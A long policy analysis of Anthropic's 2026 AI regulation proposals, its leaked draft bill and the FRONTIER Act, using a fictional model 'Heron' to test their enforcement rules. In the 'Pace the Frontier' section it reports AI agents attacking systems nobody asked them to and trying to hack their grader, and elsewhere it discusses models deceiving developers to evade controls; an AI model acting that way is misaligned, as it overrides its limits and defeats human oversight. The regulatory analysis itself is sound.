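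The public will struggle to judge how well the state enforces the law. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will combine and anonymise the information, so readers will not learn which developer an incident or warning concerned.

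## What has Anthropic proposed since June 2026?

On 10 June 2026, nine months after endorsing SB 53, Anthropic asked for a much stronger law. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The company released its *Advanced AI Framework* the same day, with provisions that legislators could adapt. In September and November, Amodei asked for more in two essays about slowing AI development.

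### Why transparency was no longer enough

In the June essay, Amodei presented transparency laws as a way to gather evidence. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but couldn't tell what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have made companies do pointless work while missing the real risks. He said Anthropic had this problem with its own RSP, where requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Disclosure would show which risks were real, and legislators could then write narrower rules.

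Amodei thought that time had come. His main evidence was Mythos, which had shown that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from models acting on their own soon after that. But transparency laws contributed little to the evidence on Mythos. Anthropic learned what the model could do by testing it, and would presumably have done so without SB 53.

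He also wrote that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This supports the view that Anthropic backed SB 53 because nothing stronger could pass, although he was writing with hindsight.

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. His main example of how to regulate them was the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a computing threshold would need testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment.

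The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects, much as in Hadfield and Clark's plan for regulatory markets. The power to block would cover only the four risks and would come with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei added that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

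Federal policy was much weaker. According to 杨 in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*, an executive order on AI that President Trump signed at the start of June gave the government access only to models that developers chose to submit, and did not require them to seek approval before deployment. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step. Axios reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

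The White House briefed AI companies on the details in August. According to press reports quoted in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026), developers could submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, and officials did not plan to publish the rules. This means a developer can refuse to take part, and the public cannot see what the government looks for. But a developer that takes part lets outsiders look at its model before release, which Anthropic's framework does not guarantee.

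### What developers would have to do

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded developers with little revenue, which SB 53 misses because it has a revenue test but no spending test. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because training a dangerous model may come to require less computing power. Newsom had raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

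Covered developers would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that they had done so. They would also publish a system card with each significant new release and a risk report at least every six months. The risk report would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses in-house. For each of the four risks, it would explain how the models' abilities could lead to harm, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains.

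Under the framework, someone who reads only the redacted public risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has all the developer's information. SB 53 requires developers to explain what they have cut, but sets no such standard. An evaluator who sees both the redacted and unredacted reports could judge whether a developer had met the standard.

Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. The definition of a serious incident is wider than California's. It would include any theft of a covered model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. It would also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increased the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom Anthropic had asked California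 to leave out of SB 1047. For example, virologists who tested the fictional model Heron under contract would be protected if they warned the authorities about its weak filter.

### The independent evaluator

Each developer would have only six months from the law's enactment to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The audit clause that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have given developers until 2030. Anthropic itself said that no mature field of evaluators existed. It proposed standards, possible licences, and public or pooled money to help the field grow, but these would take time to work. A handful of organisations would probably write most of the early reviews.

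Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the evaluation must be free of major conflicts of interest. Anthropic wanted evaluators to certify their independence, perhaps by disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. It also suggested a cooling-off period between jobs. It did not settle whether a fee from the developer counts as a financial interest. Payment from a common fund is optional, so Heron's developer might still choose and pay its own evaluator.

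Anthropic's remedies for evaluator shopping, such as ratings and random assignment, are also optional. Ratings based partly on the rigour of evaluators' public reasoning would expose careless work, but a lenient evaluator who writes well might still get a good rating.

The evaluator would publish a review of whether the risk report contained enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous and whether its redactions were justified. The evaluator would also identify any key claims it disputed, especially about the overall level of each risk. Anthropic wrote that a government agency would ideally be able to do all this work itself, and that it might eventually replace the private evaluators.

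### The enforcement menu

Anthropic wanted the law to ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and to fine companies for failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, however legislators designed the rest. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

For dangerous models, the framework offers choices instead of a single recommendation. An agency could look through the system cards, risk reports and outside reviews for four violations:

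1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The possible remedies range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" unsafe models, a standard that a legislature could meet with fines alone.

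It did not say how large the fines should be. Suppose Heron's developer earns $2 billion a year. The better filter costs $50 million a year but is worth only $10 million a year to the developer as protection against lawsuits. If the developer were certain to be fined every year it went without the filter, the fine would have to exceed $40 million, or 2% of revenue, to make the filter worth buying. If it expected to escape the fine half the time, the fine would have to exceed 4% of revenue.

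Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue for every remedy instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe was imminent, it could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers with equally capable models would have to meet the same standards.

Under another option, which Anthropic called "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked by declaring its model dangerous. But it would leave the most important judgment to the developer and the evaluator.

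If government scientists with classified knowledge concluded that Heron could help someone build a weapon, but an evaluator without that knowledge found no significant risk, the agency could not act on the scientists' opinion. It would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, even if the evaluator had worked carefully and seen everything the developer had. Anthropic hoped that a government body could eventually do the evaluation, in which case its finding could count as the outside evaluation. Legislators would then have to decide whether that body could also be the enforcer. If it could, it would be acting on its own assessment.

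The fourth violation could also punish honesty, since a developer that admits to a significant risk gives the agency grounds to sue. The ban on misleading statements and the outside review would discourage developers from understating risks, but only if someone could show that their estimates were wrong. The framework also doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a "significant risk". That makes the standard hardly clearer than the one in SB 1047, which Anthropic criticised in 2024 because nobody could apply it with confidence.

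### Would Heron's release have to wait?

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified the design. Amodei's essay suggested something similar for AI and listed "pre-release testing of models" among ideas with broad political appeal. The framework works differently. Suppose it has been law for several years and Heron's developer publishes its risk reports in January and July.

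| Date | Event | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The developer publishes a risk report on its existing models | A published review by the evaluator |
| 1 February | Heron finishes training and staff begin using it | No outside test |
| February and March | The developer tests Heron for the four risks | A summary of the results at release |
| 1 April | Heron goes on general release | A system card, but no outside opinion |
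| 1 July | The next risk report covers Heron | Access to Heron for the evaluator |
| 1 September | The evaluator's review calls Heron's filter too weak | Nothing automatic, but the agency may seek a remedy |

The developer has to finish its own tests before release because the system card must summarise them, but it does not have to wait for anyone else. In this example, customers use Heron for five months before the first compulsory outside review appears, and possibly longer, since Anthropic set no deadline for that review. A lawsuit could take even longer. A developer could also delay outside scrutiny for almost six months by releasing a model just after a risk report.

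An evaluator might see Heron earlier. The January report would have had to cover it if staff were already using it on 1 January and it was substantially riskier than the public models. The evaluator is also entitled to see the developer's most capable models, which may include unreleased ones. But the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", so the agency would not clearly have the power to stop a release after an early warning, unless use by the company's own staff counted as deployment.

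An earlier violation could delay Heron's release. If the evaluator had found in January that the developer's previous model had a dangerously weak filter, a court could forbid the developer from releasing any new covered model until it fixed the filter. The framework's strongest check before release therefore depends on the developer's record, not on a test of the new model. It might delay a safe model because of a past violation, and a developer with a clean record could still release a dangerous one.

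The framework would make outside assessment mandatory, but it would not require third-party testing before release. The system card rule would apply only to general access, so a developer could give a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, without publishing a system card. The developer's next risk report would still have to cover the model.

Regular reviews have some advantages over a test before each release. With few evaluators available, new models might have to wait for testing while equally dangerous older ones stayed in use. A risk report can also cover safeguards that the developer changed after release and models that only its staff use. But a law could keep the six-monthly reviews and also require an outside test before release for any model that is materially more capable than its predecessors, a category the framework already uses for system cards.

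### The change on pre-harm enforcement

| Question | Anthropic, July 2024 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When may the state act before harm? | When a developer lacks or ignores a protocol or makes false statements, or when catastrophe is imminent | Also when an assessment finds a significant catastrophic risk or the outside evaluation was inadequate |
| Who enforces the law? | No new agency | An agency, possibly acting only through the courts |
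| Must outsiders assess the risks? | No such request | Yes, regularly |
| What is the role of liability? | The main reason for developers to take care | An addition to regulation, with no immunity for companies that comply |

This is a change of position. In 2024 Anthropic objected to a bill that would have let California fine Heron's developer for a weak filter before anyone was harmed. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, the government could seek a fine in the same situation once the evaluator had found a significant risk. A specialist who had examined the model would make that finding, which partly answers Anthropic's earlier complaint about inexperienced officials.

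Amodei had allowed for this change in his August 2024 letter to Newsom, where he wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The framework appeared 22 months later. His explanation in June, that the risks had become definite enough to regulate, is consistent with that letter. But he had expected the rules to follow established best practices, and in 2026 Anthropic still described frontier AI evaluation as a young discipline. The danger had become clear much faster than the methods for controlling it, and the 2024 deterrence model included no good way to handle that situation.

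Anthropic kept some of its earlier caution. Court enforcement and limits on discretion both protect developers from officials' judgment, and Anthropic said policymakers could start with a lighter approach and tighten it later. It wanted Congress to override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the specific functions that regime covered.

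### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Two essays have this title. The first appeared on 12 September 2026. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had also called for a slowdown. Amodei published *Part 2* on 30 November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The incident did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar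 faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the pace of development, and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

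Embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could notice a problem with Heron during training, or discover that staff had skipped a test, months before the June framework would require a review. They would also depend less on what the company chose to write down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators could reveal such omissions, but the role Amodei described did not include authority to stop a release.

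In *Part 2*, Amodei outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing the frontier. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The new outline was stricter than the June framework in several ways. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, instead of every six months. Government agencies or organisations they license would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing" in addition to the company's own assessment (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The government could block commercial releases as well as training and internal use, through a defined administrative process. For Heron, this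 would come much closer than the June framework to the aviation model, and to what Anthropic had asked for in 2023. However, it was an early outline, and it followed the October leak of a narrower draft bill from Anthropic.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would not apply to public release, so Heron could reach customers while its developer was still waiting to use it for research.

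Two analyses suggest that the wait would gain little time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI may advance. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

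### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this was much shorter than Amodei recommended, and linked the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It planned to use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's modelling suggested that the delay would hold back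 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this estimate somewhat too low. The delay may help more by giving Anthropic time for security work.

The measure closest to model blocking was Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and stop dangerous requests, had improved. Constantin reported that this delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the aim as ensuring that safety and security kept up with development.

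The pause shows that a leading company can hold back a product on safety grounds without a court order. But Anthropic also decides when the classifiers are good enough, and it could change its mind if a rival became more competitive. In 2024, Anthropic argued that private decisions of this kind were not a sufficient safeguard.

### Reactions

Some of the most supportive responses came from people who wanted much more. Lifland supported the risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and agreed that the government should be able to block models, but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China. Lifland also doubted that any procedure could remove disputed judgments from blocking decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. The June framework has this problem too, since limiting officials'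 discretion only transfers the disputed judgment to evaluators.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, strongly agreed that states should remain free to go further than a federal law and that complying with regulation should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz was much more critical of Anthropic's broader strategy, arguing that the company pushes others to race by competing for the lead, while setting a safety standard that is still far too low.

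Sceptics of regulation focused on Anthropic's motives. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei wanted. The conservative magazine *National Review* was also unimpressed, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In June, Axios had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

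Anthropic would gain something from its proposals, because it already publishes system cards and risk reports and would have less to change than a rival that does not. But the thresholds exempt startups until they earn or spend very large sums, fines tied to global revenue would hit the biggest companies hardest, and the government could block Anthropic's own models. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to check who chooses the evaluators and writes the standards, but it is not evidence that outside testing is unnecessary.

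Politics may matter more than either group of critics. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders had joined calls for an AI bill. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House might still oppose a bill that passed.

For advocates of open models, the proposals revive the dispute over SB 1047. In an online discussion of the June essay, one commenter called it propaganda for regulatory capture, citing the blocking power and the demand that companies protect their models' weights. Anthropic's proposed rules for developers do not mention open models, although its March 2024 post discussed them at length. A large developer that publishes its weights would therefore have to follow the same rules as one that keeps them private.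 It is unclear how such a developer could meet a duty to secure weights it intends to publish.

The timing of the outside review is also a bigger problem for open models. If Heron's developer published the weights in April, a court order after the evaluator's September review could not recall the copies, so only a test before release would come early enough.

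## Did the draft bill it gave Congress match its proposals?

The AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to members of Congress only partly matches its Advanced AI Framework from June. The bill would make outside evaluation compulsory, as the framework proposed. But it would make models harder to block than most of the framework's options would, and it would give the government no power to set standards for evaluators. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

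Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft more modestly a few days later. He said policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had shared a version with a small number of congressional offices, and that this version did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company may ask Congress for less than its ideal law, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered these terms as a starting point, because negotiations often end close to the first text proposed.

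### What the draft would do

The draft bill would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. SB 53 already requires something similar in California. The main addition is that an independent evaluator would periodically assess each developer and its models.

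Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), they could certify themselves. Developers could pay them a fee that did not depend on the results. The 72-hour deadline for telling Commerce about an imminent risk would start only when the evaluator completed its assessment, so an evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently stay silent for the other seven weeks.

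To block a model under the draft bill, Commerce would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and show that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the other risk in the June framework, would not be a ground for blocking a model, although the draft covers it elsewhere.

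The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. A judge could read the evaluator's report as evidence but would not have to presume it was right. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Under the draft, no other federal "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim reported that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would keep their child safety and civil rights laws.

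The imminence requirement is the draft's largest departure from Anthropic's June proposal, under which a significant risk could be enough. On this point, the draft is closer to the company's July 2024 letter on SB 1047.

### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 after months of negotiation with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had long wanted a Democratic partner for a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had persuaded her to support such a bill.

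The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on larger developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and have a third party audit its compliance every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization". Anthropic's June framework would require many more companies to retain an evaluator, because its thresholds for revenue, spending and computing power are all much lower.

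To get a licence, an evaluator must show Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, and how it will keep up with new technology. Commerce must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete. It must also do so if models the evaluator has approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the recommended corrections. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless evaluator might lose its licence but would rarely have to compensate victims.

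The evaluator reviews the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only the developer's staff use. It has to judge whether these measures are good enough, whereas the yearly auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is hard to apply because an evaluator might have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of an epidemic. A very useful model could also pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

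The evaluator is entitled to access staff, systems and unredacted records. It must report to Commerce and the developer at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the evaluator has another seven to say whether it thinks that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator must send a supplementary report within seven days. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill, like Anthropic's framework, does not require an outsider to test or approve a new model before release.

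The draft bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of the developer's size. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Violating it can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

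The bill is less clear about a developer whose safeguards are inadequate but whose model poses no imminent risk. A developer that refuses to hire an evaluator, give it access or answer its report can owe $1 million a day. Ignoring the evaluator's advice is not clearly a violation, because the developer only has to describe what it has done or intends to do. Whether the developer must fix its safeguards would depend largely on rules Commerce must write on when corrective action is mandatory.

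The bill was still before Congress when Politico published Anthropic's draft. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. According to Bot Mutiny, Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than those negotiations had produced.

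### Framework, draft and FRONTIER Act compared

| Question | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What standards must evaluators meet? | Standards and possibly licences | Registration and self-certification | A Commerce licence, which Commerce can revoke |
| Who pays them? | Evaluators can have no financial interest in the developer, and a common fund is optional | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the results | The same rule for yearly audits, while Commerce writes conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators |
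| Who can block a model? | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later court review |
| What risk is enough? | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three sources | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Left open | Commerce, before a court that does not defer to it | The Secretary at a hearing, then the developer in court |
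| What state law does it preempt? | Only what an equally strong federal regime covers | Disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and the blocking of models | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Can officials update the rules? | An agency reviews who is covered at least once a year | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce can update most rules but can only raise the thresholds for coverage |

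The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act most closely on payment. TechCrunch asked how Anthropic's proposal would keep fees from influencing evaluations, and the same question applies to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits. The Act's licensed evaluators would also work for the developers they judge, though Commerce could revoke the licence of an evaluator that was too lenient.

Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, as Hashim conceded. It has good provisions on developers' security, and it deals with models that escape containment and with the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act does not list automated research among its catastrophic risks. Oddly, it also lets Commerce raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so if dangerous models come to need less computing to train, the law will not cover some of them.

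### A dangerous model and no known plot

Suppose the developer of the fictional model Heron is large enough to need an evaluator under either bill. Heron has been on general release since April. On 1 September the evaluator concludes that Heron gives serious help with making a biological weapon and that its filter does not stop this. Investigators know of nobody planning an attack.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have to decide whether the risk was imminent, and the 72-hour duty would not apply if it found the risk serious but not imminent. An evaluator that hoped the developer would hire it again might prefer that conclusion.

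If the evaluator did report the risk, Commerce would have to build its own case. It might have little evidence beyond the evaluator's findings, and Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Commerce would have to persuade the judge that Heron's help was real, that someone might foreseeably use it to kill or injure more than 50 people, and that this risk was imminent. The developer's experts could dispute each point. Even if Commerce proved them all, the judge would have to consider the developer's lost revenue and the customers who rely on Heron for harmless work. Heron would stay on sale in the meantime unless the court granted a temporary order.

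Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have until 4 September to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce if it thought the risk was imminent. The Secretary could give the developer notice and a chance to fix the filter, then serve a provisional order on, say, 7 September. If there was no time for notice, the Secretary could skip it but would have to explain why in writing. The order could be narrow, for example stopping Heron from answering biology questions until it had a better filter.

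The developer could ask for a hearing by 17 September, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Without a final order, the restriction would lapse by 22 October. A final order would last 90 days and the Secretary could renew it, but once it was issued the developer could ask a court to overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary would also have to lift the order at any point if the developer made Heron safe enough. The better filter costs $50 million a year, which equals the maximum fine for defying the order for five days.

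The result under either bill depends on the meaning of "imminent". Press accounts of Anthropic's draft do not include a definition. The word ordinarily means "about to happen", and Heron's developer would argue that no attack is imminent if investigators know of no plot. Commerce could reply that attackers do not announce their plans and that anyone could start using Heron today.

Cimino compared the blocking power with emergency powers over workplace hazards, and the comparison helps Commerce. Federal workplace safety law lets a court act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to kill someone before the normal enforcement process could remove it. A machine without a guard can meet that test even if nobody is reaching into it. But workers use the machine every day, whereas years might pass before anyone tried to make a pathogen with Heron. A judge who owed Commerce no deference could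 reasonably refuse to block Heron.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. The risk therefore has to exist now, though an attack may be far off. Heron probably meets the definition because it is on sale, gives help that is not publicly available, and has a filter that does not work.

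The developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, because every dangerous model on sale presents a risk now. Courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. The Secretary could answer that Congress can define its terms, and that the word still excludes dangers that will arise only if a model or the world changes. The Secretary's argument seems better, but federal judges now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so the Secretary might still lose.

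The June framework would have let the agency seek a remedy based solely on the evaluator's finding of a significant risk, so nobody would have had to settle the question.

### Why Anthropic wanted a court to decide

If the broad reading is right, the FRONTIER Act would let one political appointee restrict almost any model that had a dangerous ability and weak safeguards. Anthropic had recently seen how such a power might be used. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that shut down two of the company's most advanced models, including Fable 5. Politico, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, traced the decision to "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives. Some people in the industry worried that officials could now restrict access to their technology on a whim. Even Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to take a model down first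 and argue later, called the Fable 5 action terribly ad hoc and thought it had permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and the reliability of American technology.

The White House had also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The administration had blacklisted the company as well. In August, Judge Rita Lin voided the blacklist and called the government's justification "slim", as MINT Research (2026) noted. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions in the case. A second designation was still before an appeals court.

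A company with this history has good reason to want shutdowns to involve written evidence and a judge. An official who can shut down a product with a phone call can also threaten to, and the company may give in on something unrelated to safety. The draft's court procedure and its ban on action by other agencies would make such threats less credible.

But these provisions might not have protected Fable 5. Cimino said that the blocking power would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security authorities. If he was right about the text, officials could still use export controls against a future model. The ban on action by other agencies might not help either, because Commerce runs most of the export control system.

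The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem more directly. It makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The Secretary must explain the danger, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. Officials could still avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country. But on Cimino's account of the draft, the Act, which critics preferred, would protect Anthropic better against a repeat of June than the company's own bill would.

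The FRONTIER Act also leaves some room for abuse. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A hostile Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, which is a long time in this industry. The June framework included the option of an emergency order that lapses unless a court upholds it. That would have been a sensible compromise, but the draft, as reported, did not use it.

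### The criticisms and Cimino's reply

Fear of officials does not explain the draft's weak rules for evaluators. A hostile department could also abuse a licensing power, for example by refusing licences to evaluators that cleared a company it disliked, but the draft could have limited that danger by putting basic standards of competence and independence into the statute. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that, without standards, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June, when Amodei wanted standards for evaluators.

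On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He called the right approach "scalpel-like". In his view, common federal rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, while the draft left states their whistleblower and ordinary liability laws. Stanciuc reported that he admitted the wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic would make it clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

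If Anthropic made that change, a state could fill part of the gap that Bullock identified. But the draft compares poorly with the Atomic Energy Act, which Cimino also cited as a precedent for federal preemption. Under that law, a federal agency licenses reactors and sets their safety standards, whereas Anthropic's draft provides no licensing for models or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought the draft clearly fell short of the very strong standard that Cimino described.

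The critics also worried that the federal rules would be hard to update. Under the draft, Congress would have to pass another law to improve the rules for evaluators. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Anthropic had itself asked for adaptable regulation in 2024.

Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and was now general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it in use. This omission is less serious than it looks, because Commerce would already have proved an imminent risk of mass casualties before the judge weighed the costs of an order. Even then, though, the clause would give the judge only reasons to refuse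 the order.

Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. This follows if the draft closes state courts to such cases and leaves only one demanding route through federal court. The public could then have fewer ways to stop a dangerous model, even though the draft was meant to create a power to block one.

Cimino replied that halting a model is a substantial power and that a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said Anthropic wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court, with the support of an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That fairly describes the June framework, but the leaked draft also requires the risk to be imminent and gives the evaluator's assessment no special weight.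 Heron would clearly qualify under the standard Cimino described.

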